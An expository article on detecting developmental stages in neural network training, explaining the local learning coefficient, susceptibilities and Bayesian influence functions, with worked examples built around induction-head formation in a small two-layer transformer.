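# Tracking how a neural network responds to data changes across training checkpoints, to detect developmental stages

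## Checkpoints, stages and the small transformer used as the test case

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, in many thousands of small steps. Engineers usually save copies of the weights along the way, and each copy, called a checkpoint, records the network at one step. Researchers can use a checkpoint to estimate how the network's behaviour would change if some of its training data counted for slightly more or slightly less. Any such measure is a data-response signal. Researchers compute one at successive checkpoints and look for steps where its pattern shifts, because the network may have reorganized internally there. Much of this work on language models comes from Timaeus, a research organization, and from mathematicians at the University of Melbourne, who took their tools from statistical physics and Bayesian statistics.

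A training run is usually tracked by its loss curve. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If token y follows the context x, the loss on that token is −log p(y | x), which is small when the model gave y a high probability and large when it gave y a low one. The loss curve plots the average of this quantity over many tokens, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Averaging makes the curve steadier, but it also hides sudden changes that affect only a few tokens. For example, if the loss on one token in a hundred suddenly drops by 2 nats, the average drops by only 0.02 nats.

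Such hidden steps do occur in real training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the losses of individual tokens through pre-training and finds that each tends to drop within a short window, at its own time, while the average loss falls smoothly. The paper shows trajectories with a strong signal, five from each of ten stretches of training, so they establish that sharp steps happen throughout a run but not what share of tokens behaves this way. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They split each change in loss along different directions in weight space, group the samples whose losses change together, and recover groups that correspond to recognizable skills in synthetic arithmetic and English text.

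Researchers can't tell from a smooth loss curve which checkpoints to examine, so they need another signal. To test one, they need a network whose internal changes during training are already understood.

### Induction heads

The change researchers know best occurs in transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer uses attention heads to move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and brings in information from those with the most weight. Some heads come to specialize in repetition. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that repeats in a text, so a reader can predict the second token by copying it from the pair's first occurrence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the second token follow the first at most 5% of the time in general, because a more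 common pair could be predicted from word frequencies without copying.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, in which the tokenizer splits the name Dursley into D, urs and ley. When D appears a second time, a model that has learned only how frequent each token is is unlikely to predict urs, but a model that can copy what followed the first D can predict it.

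Two attention heads do the copying. In the first layer, a previous-token head records at the position of urs that the preceding token was D. In the second layer, an induction head at the second D finds the position marked as preceded by D and raises the probability that the token there, urs, comes next. Together the two heads form the induction circuit. Neither is much use for copying alone, and the induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it depends on that head's output.

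These heads form in a fairly narrow window of training. In the models that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues trained for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that in-context learning (the ability to predict better by using earlier text) improves sharply in this window and that the training loss has a small bump. The bump doesn't show what changed, and part of the change cancels out in the average loss. Olsson and colleagues found that after the window, the models predict better when a pair of tokens repeats and worse when a token is followed by something different from last time.

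### What "phase transition" can mean

People often call the arrival of induction heads a phase transition, a term with at least three meanings. Sometimes it describes only the shape of a plot, in which some score stays flat, climbs quickly and flattens again. Several mechanisms can produce this S-shaped curve, including two parts of a network becoming useful only once both exist.

In a stricter sense, the phrase refers to the path of training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses "dynamical transition" for cases where the weights stay near one configuration and then move quickly to a qualitatively different one. The paper studies a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one has only two hidden dimensions, so its weights can be drawn as arrows in a plane. The loss sits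 on plateaus separated by sudden drops, during which the arrows rearrange from one regular polygon into another.

The remaining sense, the Bayesian phase transition, concerns the amount of data rather than the path of training. A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over all possible weights given n samples of data. A Bayesian phase transition happens when, as n grows past some critical value, most of the probability jumps from one region of weight space to another. As n grows, the posterior goes from favouring simple solutions, even if their loss is high, to favouring low-loss solutions, even if they are complex. This kind of transition can be defined exactly. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian one. Their toy model supports this, but for transformers the link remains an analogy, and Hoogland and colleagues treat it as one.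 The more modest term "developmental stage" means a period of training with its own pattern of internal change, bounded by points where the pattern shifts, and implies nothing about posteriors.

### The local learning coefficient

To find stages in a transformer, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a solution's complexity. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many different weights give the same predictions. The LLC describes how fast the set of nearly-as-good weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. For a network with a single weight w and the loss w², the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The width of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the exponent 1/2 is the LLC. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is proportional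 to ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Making ε ten thousand times smaller shrinks the interval a hundredfold for w² but only tenfold for w⁴, so the weight has more freedom under w⁴ and the solution counts as less complex. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. Curvature doesn't affect the LLC either, so 5w² has the same LLC as w² even though it is steeper. Nobody can calculate the exponent exactly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how far their average loss rises above the checkpoint's.

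### The 3-million-parameter model

The network Hoogland and colleagues used for this has become the standard test case. It is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. Most transformers alternate attention with multilayer perceptron blocks, but this one has only attention, so the sixteen heads are the obvious parts to study. It has 3,355,016 parameters, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens (cut down from GPT-2's) and a context of 1,024 tokens.

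Hoogland and colleagues trained the transformer for 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Each step used 100 contexts, for a total of about 5 billion tokens, without repeating any data. They kept the learning rate constant, so scheduled changes to it can't have caused the boundaries between stages. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. Training took about 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and estimating the LLC across the checkpoints took around 200 hours.

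The LLC curve divides this run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. The changes in loss and LLC below come from the first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| Stage | Training steps | What the model learns | Change in test loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | which token tends to follow which (bigrams) | −2.33 | +26.4 |
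| LM2 | 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form; in-context learning appears | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | no significant change found | −0.34 | +1.77 |

About four fifths of the fall in loss happens in LM1 and LM2, before the induction circuit exists. The last two rows make the case for a second signal better than any argument. LM4 and LM5 lower the loss by similar amounts, yet in LM4 the model acquires a new mechanism and the LLC climbs by 8.62, while in LM5 Hoogland and colleagues found nothing of note and the LLC climbs by 1.77. (LM5 is also nearly four times as long, so the slope of the loss does differ between them.)

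Separate measurements support the descriptions in the middle column. At the end of LM1, the model's predictions are as close as they ever get to the bigram frequencies of the training text, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Only after this point does zeroing out the model's information about token positions hurt its performance. During LM2, the heads that later form the induction circuit start to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state, well before their attention patterns look unusual. In LM3, two first-layer heads begin to put more attention on the preceding token, and continue to do so through LM4.

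In LM4, two second-layer heads start to attend back to earlier occurrences of a token, and the model gets better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th. The induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, measures this behavior in the heads, but its definition differs between versions of the study. In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues define it as attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token after the first occurrence, which fits the copying mechanism. The appendix to the revision describes attention to the first occurrence itself, which does not fit that mechanism.

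Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. In some of the earlier captions, the numbering starts from one, so the same heads appear as heads 2 and 5 of layer 1 and heads 7 and 8 of layer 2.

### How the boundaries were set

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at each checkpoint and smoothed the results with a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical curve fit). They then computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, since both loss and LLC change more slowly as training goes on. They placed a boundary wherever the curve levels off, meaning its slope is zero. The slope may not quite reach zero where the curve pauses during a rise, so they also accepted points where the slope is within a set tolerance of zero and the curve is flatter than at neighbouring points. The boundaries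 depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgment.

The strongest evidence for the five stages is that the LLC shows LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs, which used different starting weights and data order. The evidence for LM5 is weaker, because it splits into further stages in three of the five runs and the late estimates are noisy. The first version of the study also tried an independent method, which follows the model's outputs through training and looks for sharp turns in their path. It found turns near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4, but none matching the other two boundaries.

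The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The estimates are still stable if the sampling stays close enough to the checkpoint, but Hoogland and colleagues call the reason for this an open problem. They also chose their measures of bigrams, positions and heads to see what had changed in each stage, so some of the agreement between stages and skills comes from having looked for it. The fall of the LLC in LM3 has no accepted explanation, whereas complexity rises in the Bayesian transitions that motivated the method. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version, is more careful than its predecessor. It drops "drives" from the title and claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link.

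Later papers on the same model use checkpoints near these boundaries rather than on them. Wang and colleagues take step 900 as the end of LM1, 9,000 as the end of LM3, 17,500 as the end of LM4 and 49,900 as the end of training. A 500-step gap is small compared with LM4, which lasts 8,500 steps, but it is a quarter of the length of LM3.

Statistics already had a way to measure a response to the data, the influence function, which gives the change in an estimate when one observation counts for slightly more. In April 2025, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related measure for neural networks, the susceptibility, which is the first-order response of a component's expected loss to a small change in the data distribution. The paper tested it on this same 3-million-parameter transformer.

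## Choosing which response to measure

Every data-response signal combines a change to the data with a quantity that might respond to it. Susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions (BIFs) both slightly increase the weight of some data, but they track different quantities. A susceptibility measures how the loss of one component responds, so it links attention heads to the data they handle. A BIF measures how the loss on another sample responds, so it links pieces of data to each other. Finding which part of a network reorganized therefore requires susceptibilities, while finding which data the network has started to treat alike requires the BIF.

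### Susceptibilities

Let q be the distribution of the training text and q′ the distribution of some other text, such as computer code. Baker and colleagues mix the two:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

With h = 0.01, one percent of the text is code. The loss on the mixture is L_h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), where L(w) is the loss on q for a network with weights w, and ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q.

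The obvious way to measure the effect of h is to train one network on q and another on q_h. Baker and colleagues instead work out how a probability distribution over weights would shift. This distribution is the tempered posterior, which they localize around a checkpoint w₀:

p_h(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_h(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss. The number of samples n and the inverse temperature β appear only as a product, and a larger product penalizes high loss more heavily. The second term, whose strength is γ, favours weights near the checkpoint.

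The next ingredient is the observable. Split the weights into v, those of the chosen component C, and u, all the others. The component observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀) [L(w) − L(w₀)]

The delta function fixes all weights outside the component at their checkpoint values, so φ_C is the rise in the network's loss when only the component's weights vary. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe the average of φ_C as a measure of slack. A head has slack if its weights can vary a lot without raising the loss much.

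The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes with h, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d E_h[φ_C]/dh, at h = 0

The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetization changes with an external field.

### Why no retraining is needed

A short calculation shows that the derivative requires the posterior at only one value of h. An average under the posterior is a ratio, E_h[φ] = N(h)/Z(h), where Z(h) is the integral of the exponential above over all weights and N(h) is the same integral with the integrand multiplied by φ(w).

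Only the term −nβ L_h(w) depends on h, and its derivative is −nβ ΔL(w). Differentiating either integral therefore multiplies its integrand by −nβ ΔL(w). At h = 0 this gives

(dN/dh)/Z = −nβ E[φ ΔL] and (dZ/dh)/Z = −nβ E[ΔL]

By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is (dN/dh)/Z − (N/Z)·(dZ/dh)/Z, so

dE_h[φ]/dh = −nβ (E[φ ΔL] − E[φ] E[ΔL])

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

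χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Every average on the right is taken over the original posterior, where h = 0. Researchers can therefore draw one set of weight samples near a checkpoint for each component, using noisy gradient steps (a method called SGLD), and evaluate any number of alternative data sets on the same samples.

Baker and colleagues use a mixture containing 10% q′ as the target, rather than q′ itself, because the checkpoint may be nowhere near a minimum of the loss on q′ alone. This makes the estimates ten times smaller. The change is harmless because the scale of h is arbitrary, but it means that the sizes of susceptibilities are not comparable across data sets. A data set that differs greatly from the training text can produce a larger number than one that resembles it, even if the head has no special role in it. Comparing two heads on the same data set avoids this problem.

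### Susceptibility to a single token

The loss on q′ is an average over tokens, so the susceptibility is an average too. For token y after context x, the per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

where ℓ_xy(w) is the loss on that token. Averaging χ_xy over the tokens of q′ gives back χ. Baker and colleagues tested this on their estimates by plotting averaged per-token values against susceptibilities that they had measured directly, for every head and data set. The correlation was 0.958 and the slope 9.79, close to the 10 that the 10% mixture implies.

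To see how the sign arises, suppose the sampler returns five sets of weights near a checkpoint. For each set, the table lists the rise in loss from varying one head and the excess loss ℓ_xy − L on two tokens, A and B.

| Weight sample | Rise in the component's loss | Excess loss on A | Excess loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
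| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For A, the products of the two columns average 0.084. The product of the means is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the covariance is 0.024 and the susceptibility is −0.024. For B, the products average 0.036, so the covariance is −0.024 and the susceptibility is +0.024. The two tokens have the same mean excess loss, so measuring the average loss would not distinguish them.

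Weight changes that damage the head make A harder to predict, as one would expect if the head helps to predict A. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". The same changes make B easier to predict, which suggests that the head was making B less likely, perhaps by favouring a different continuation. They call this "suppression". A negative susceptibility therefore means that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive one means that it makes the token harder to predict.

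A head's susceptibility for a token also depends on the context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 of the 3-million-parameter transformer tends to have a positive susceptibility for "to" as an ordinary English word and a negative one for "to" inside a LaTeX command.

The sign of a per-token value depends on where zero is set. Before analysing a table of these values, Baker and colleagues standardize it, which includes subtracting each head's mean over all the tokens in the table. This removes a term, Cov[φ_C, L], that is the same for every token, and it also moves the zero point. A negative value now means that the head supports this token more than it supports the average token in the table, so a value near zero can change sign when someone adds other texts. Even without this step, as Wang and Murfet note, the per-token susceptibility is unique only up to a constant that does not depend on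 the token.

The other complication is that the estimate is not a plain covariance, because its averages come from different samples. The delta function applies to φ_C but not to the average of ΔL on its own. Baker and colleagues therefore compute the average of the products and the average of φ_C from samples in which only the component's weights vary, but the token's mean excess loss from samples in which all weights vary. If the mean excess loss on A were 0.3 in those full samples rather than 0.2, the estimate would become −0.084 + 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.006, and the head would seem to oppose A slightly. Standardizing corrects this only to the extent that the discrepancy is the same for all tokens. Judging published susceptibilities therefore requires knowing which samples went into each average.

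Expression and suppression also differ from the effect of switching a head off. Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the change in loss after zeroing a head's output, for two heads and two data sets, and found almost no correlation. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry new information. It also means that switching heads off cannot be used to check the sign of a susceptibility.

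### The link to the refined LLC

To estimate the LLC, researchers multiply the average rise in loss around the checkpoint by nβ. If only one component's weights vary, the same formula gives that component's refined LLC, nβ E[φ_C]. A susceptibility therefore approximates the rate at which a head's refined LLC, a measure of its complexity, would change as the data shifted toward q′, divided by (nβ)².

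The match is only approximate because a shift in the data changes the refined LLC in two ways. The posterior moves, and the loss that defines the LLC also changes from L to L_h. The component observable keeps the original loss L, so the susceptibility includes only the movement of the posterior. Differentiating nβ E_h[L_h(w) − L_h(w₀)] gives both parts:

rate of change of the refined LLC = (nβ)² χ + nβ E[ΔL(w) − ΔL(w₀)]

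Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 for the 3-million-parameter model. With that value, the head in the worked example has a refined LLC of 30 × 0.3 = 9. Moving 1% of the data's weight onto token A changes the refined LLC in two ways. The shift in the posterior changes it by 900 × (−0.024) × 0.01 = −0.216. The change in the definition of the loss adds 30 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.06, if A has no excess loss at the checkpoint itself. Because the two effects can have opposite signs, a negative susceptibility does not by itself prove that a head would become simpler with more of that data.

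### Bayesian influence functions

For the BIF, the change is to the weight of one sample. Write the total training loss as the sum of a_i ℓ_i(w), where ℓ_i is the loss on sample i and each weight a_i is normally 1. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of sample i on an observable φ as the derivative of φ's posterior average with respect to a_i. The same quotient-rule calculation as before turns it into a covariance. If the observable is the loss on sample j, the result is

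BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j]

A negative value means that giving i more weight would lower the loss on j. We can make a rough comparison with the worked example by treating the two excess-loss columns as plain losses from samples of the whole network. Their products average 0.014 and the product of their means is 0.04, so the BIF is 0.04 − 0.014 = +0.026. This means that giving A more weight would raise the loss on B.

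The formula is symmetric, so i influences j as much as j influences i. A sample's influence on itself is the negative of a variance, so it is never positive. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) excludes each token's influence on itself from averages over groups of tokens, since these values could otherwise dominate.

Kreer and colleagues often divide the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation between −1 and 1, because samples whose losses vary a lot can otherwise dominate. Their plots omit the minus sign, so a positive correlation there means that the samples help each other. Readers need to check the sign convention before interpreting any plot. In Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most highly correlated token pairs included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". Comparing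 tokens takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes a loss for each one.

At an early checkpoint, the optimizer has not yet reached most of the data. For these unseen samples, Lee and colleagues define influence by taking the derivative at a_i = 0, so the BIF describes the response to introducing a sample rather than to repeating it.

### Why the classical influence function fails at early checkpoints

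The classical influence function follows a single set of weights instead of a distribution. It assumes that training has reached a minimum w₀, where the gradient of the total loss is zero. If a_i increases slightly, the minimum moves, and the gradient must still be zero at its new position. Differentiating that condition gives

∇ℓ_i + H · dw/da_i = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Solving for dw/da_i and applying the chain rule to the loss on sample j gives

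IF(i, j) = −∇ℓ_jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

Kreer and colleagues relate the BIF to this formula. If the minimum is unique and H is invertible, then with enough data the posterior is close to a Gaussian centered at w₀ with covariance H⁻¹. Replacing each loss by its linear approximation then turns −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] into the classical formula. The BIF also includes terms from the curvature of the individual losses, but these terms matter less with more data.

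Neither assumption holds at a checkpoint in mid-training. The gradient is not zero, so the network is not at a minimum, and the formula only describes how a minimum moves. Inverting the Hessian is also a problem, because it means dividing by the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the Hessian's principal directions. If these are 10, 0.001 and −0.5, their inverses are 0.1, 1,000 and −2, so an almost flat direction dominates the answer and a direction that curves downward contributes with the wrong sign. If a weight has no effect on the loss, one eigenvalue is zero and the inverse does not exist, which happens in neural networks even at the end of training.

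The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 1, the inverses in the example become about 0.09, 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues tried damping on a small network whose correct influences they could calculate. The damped formula produced trends over training similar to the BIF's. Damping therefore makes the classical method usable at early checkpoints, but its results depend on γ.

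The BIF has the same dependence, because the local posterior contains its own γ. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the local BIF is the damped influence function with the same γ. Their proof assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum. Away from a minimum, the BIF still exists because the loss is never negative and the term in γ keeps the posterior's integral finite. But the samples then tend to drift from the checkpoint toward lower loss, so the measured response partly reflects weights that training has yet to reach. Baker and colleagues also define the local susceptibility at a minimum, and the same caution applies.

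Kreer and colleagues also compared predictions with actual retraining. They trained image classifiers on many random subsets of a data set and checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The BIF did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading method that approximates the Hessian with easily inverted blocks. EK-FAC did better when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, a result they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. At the scale of the induction-head experiments, one would therefore choose the BIF for reasons other than accuracy: it doesn't require a converged network, it covers attention layers (EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional ones), and it yields all token pairs at once.

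### One posterior, two observables

Physicists would derive both signals from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior's normalizing integral:

F = −log ∫ exp(−Σ a_i ℓ_i(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²) dw

Differentiating F with respect to a_j gives the average loss on sample j. Differentiating again with respect to a_i gives −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j], which is the BIF, as Lee and colleagues point out. To get a susceptibility, we add a term −sφ_C to the exponent and use the mixture loss. Differentiating with respect to s gives the average of φ_C, and differentiating that with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives χ. The BIF and the susceptibility are both first-order responses to a change in the data and second derivatives of a free energy.

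Agreement between the two signals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a sampler that explores the neighbourhood of a checkpoint badly can distort both in the same way. The signals also overlap. Averaging the BIF between one token and all the tokens of the training text gives −Cov[ℓ_xy, L], which is, apart from a constant, the token's susceptibility when the "component" is the entire network. A table of BIFs thus contains the response of the whole network but not how that response divides among heads. Researchers can recover part of that division by letting only some weights vary during sampling. In their language models, Kreer and colleagues usually vary only the attention weights.

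### Retraining, and adding up influence along the path

The most direct way to test a sample's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means training once with the sample and once without it, then comparing the losses on other samples at each step. Lee and colleagues did this for a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, and during this stage training on the dog helps it learn the sparrow. Later it learns to separate mammals from birds, and training on the dog hinders it from learning the sparrow. The retraining runs, the BIF and a calculation from the theory of such networks all show this change of sign. The results slightly overstate how well the BIF agrees with retraining, because Lee and colleagues plotted the BIF with the sampling settings that correlated best with retraining.

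Leave-one-out runs are rarely practical for language models. Testing 1,000 samples on the 3-million-parameter transformer, at one 6-hour run each, would take 6,000 hours on one A100. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that removing a sample can have noisy and idiosyncratic effects on any one run, so a reliable estimate requires averaging over many. Retraining also measures something different from the BIF. A run without the sample starts to differ from the original when the sample would first have appeared, so its loss at step 10,000 reflects everything that followed, whereas the BIF at step 10,000 concerns only a small change around that checkpoint.

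Path-summing methods estimate the cumulative effect without retraining. TracIn adds up the agreement between two samples' gradients at a series of checkpoints. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximates how slightly down-weighting one sample would affect later updates and, through them, the final parameters. Such methods do not need a converged network and can account for when the sample appeared. To reduce computation, SOURCE divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stationary within each one, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. That assumption is least plausible for a segment that spans a stage boundary, where the network is changing most.

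The sum itself is the larger problem for finding stages. If a sample contributes −0.3 to another sample's loss in one stage and +0.3 in the next, the total is zero, the same as for a sample that never mattered. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility but do not show it happening in TracIn or SOURCE. Zero may be the correct answer for a question about the finished network, but it hides the change of sign that someone looking for a stage boundary needs to see.

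| Question | Signal to use | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads support or oppose this kind of data at this checkpoint? | Susceptibility, per token if the context matters | What would happen if the head were switched off; how responses to different data sets compare in size |
| Which samples or tokens help or hinder each other at this checkpoint? | BIF | Which head is responsible, unless only that head's weights vary during sampling |
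| How complex is one head's part of the solution? | Refined LLC | Which tokens account for a change in it |
| How would a converged network respond to more weight on one sample? | Damped classical influence function, or the BIF | How much of the answer depends on the choice of γ |
| What would the losses have been without this sample? | Leave-one-out retraining, averaged over runs | Which of the sample's appearances, or which stage, caused the difference |
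| What did this sample contribute over the whole run? | TracIn or SOURCE | When it mattered, and whether opposite effects cancelled |

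## Why the response should change at a stage boundary

In the linear network that learns eight living things, training on the dog helps the network learn the sparrow at first but hinders it later. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect such changes whenever a network passes from one stage to the next. They start from a Bayesian posterior in which two solutions compete, and predict that the BIF can change sign at a transition and that its size should peak there.

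### Two competing solutions

Suppose that nearly all of the posterior's probability lies in two regions of weight space, U and V. The solution in U is simple but fits the data less well, and the solution in V is more complex but fits better. Lee and colleagues call such regions phases. The probability of a phase is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

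where L is the average loss at the best weights in the phase and λ is the LLC there. The log-odds of the two phases are the difference between their free energies:

log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ n (L_V − L_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

The loss term is negative because V fits better, and its magnitude grows in proportion to n. The complexity term is positive but grows only with log n, so the posterior moves from simple solutions to complex ones as n grows.

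For example, suppose the complexities are 10 and 50 and V's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per sample. The log-odds are then 40 log n − 0.01n.

| Samples n | Complexity term, 40 log n | Loss term, 0.01n | Log-odds of U over V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 276.3 | 10 | +266 |
| 40,000 | 423.9 | 400 | +24 |
| 42,600 | 426.4 | 426 | +0.4 |
| 45,000 | 428.6 | 450 | −21 |

The preference switches abruptly near n = 42,600. Each further sample lowers the log-odds by about 0.009 at that point, so U's share of the probability falls from 99% to 1% over about 1,000 samples.

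The tiny autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied is a real example with two phases. The LLC is 7 and the loss is 0.069 when its weight arrows form a pentagon, compared with 8.5 and 0.048 when they form a hexagon. The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds ½ to the LLC. The formula puts the switch near n = 445. This estimate is rougher than the one in the made-up example because the formula omits some smaller terms, and the two terms it keeps are only about 9 each here. Chen and colleagues sampled this network's posterior and confirmed that the main transition predicted by the theory occurs.

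Complexity can also fall. If both phases have the same loss, the term in n vanishes, and the probability moves to the phase with the lower LLC as data accumulates. Lee and colleagues call this a type-B transition. Stage LM3 of the 3-million-parameter transformer doesn't fit this description, because the test loss fell by 0.18 nats along with the LLC. Going by these two terms, a solution with both lower loss and lower complexity should have had most of the probability all along.

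### Splitting the covariance

The BIF between samples i and j is minus the covariance of their losses. Let π be the share of the posterior in U. Lee and colleagues apply the law of total covariance, a standard identity, to split the covariance by phase:

Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] = π Cov_U[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] + (1 − π) Cov_V[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] + π(1 − π) Δ_i Δ_j

Here Δ_i is the average loss on sample i in U minus its average loss in V. The terms with Cov_U and Cov_V form the within-phase part, which describes how the losses on samples i and j vary together inside each phase. The term with Δ_i Δ_j is the between-phase part, which arises because some weight samples come from U and others from V. If both losses are higher in U, they rise and fall together across the weight samples, even if they are unrelated inside each phase.

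Take gaps of Δ_i = 0.8 and Δ_j = 0.5, and a covariance of −0.02 inside both phases.

| Share of the less probable phase | Within-phase part | Between-phase part | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.02 | +0.004 | +0.016 |
| 5.3% | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.02 | +0.1 | −0.08 |

Giving more weight to i would raise the loss on j at a 1/99 split but lower it at an even split, where the effect is five times as large. With the log-odds from the previous example, the BIF stays negative for only about 640 samples, so a researcher who measured it every few thousand samples would probably miss the change.

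In this example, the BIF changes sign because the between-phase part briefly outweighs the within-phase part, and the BIF then returns to its old value. The sign can also change because the covariances within the two phases differ. If the covariance in V were +0.03 instead of −0.02, the BIF would settle at −0.03 and the change of sign would be permanent.

The predicted peak comes from the factor π(1 − π), which is largest when the phases are equally probable. Its height also depends on Δ_i Δ_j, so the largest peaks should occur for the samples on which the two phases disagree most. If the argument holds, the peaks would show which data a transition concerns as well as when it happens. A peak points upward, which indicates harm, if the transition improves the prediction of one sample and worsens that of the other. Lee and colleagues also point to physics, where susceptibilities diverge at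 phase transitions and are often the clearest sign of one.

The same identity applies to a component's susceptibility, with the component's observable replacing one of the losses. The between-phase part is harder to obtain here because only the component's weights vary. The induction circuit needs heads in two layers, so a sampler that varies only one head may be unable to move from a solution without the circuit to one with it.

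### Whether the sampler reaches both phases

The derivation uses the whole posterior, but researchers measure the BIF under a local posterior that penalizes distance from one checkpoint. If the sampler never leaves the checkpoint's phase, π is effectively 0 or 1 and the between-phase part is missing. The measured BIF would then step from −Cov_U to −Cov_V as training crosses the boundary, rather than peak there. In the example above, where the two covariances are equal, the measured BIF would be +0.02 at every checkpoint and would not show the transition.

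Lee and colleagues present localization as a way to tie the BIF to individual checkpoints, but their derivation doesn't include it. One possible reply is to make each checkpoint's neighbourhood the object of study. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point on the training path as a "local Bayesian model" and studies the network through it. Confining the sampler to that neighbourhood is then not a defect, but the two-phase argument no longer gives a reason to expect peaks. Only the within-phase part remains, and the theory doesn't predict how that part should change.

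Researchers also have to choose the size of the neighbourhood. The inverse temperature β and the localization strength γ are both part of the definition of the local posterior, but Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to set them. They add that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, which can bias the estimates. A weaker γ makes the other phase more accessible in principle, but the sampler must still find it within a limited number of steps.

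### Gradient descent and Bayesian updating

The argument concerns Bayesian transitions, but gradient descent produces the checkpoints. Lee and colleagues use the Bayesian process as an idealized model of the optimizer's path. They then test the model's predictions on networks trained in the usual way, and these tests don't require the analogy to be exact. They acknowledge that the link between the two processes is the main theoretical gap in their work.

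*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise says that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages of ordinary training is conjectural. Bayesian learning favours singular solutions, which have many different weights around them that fit almost equally well. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect the same of gradient descent, although empirical evidence for it is growing.

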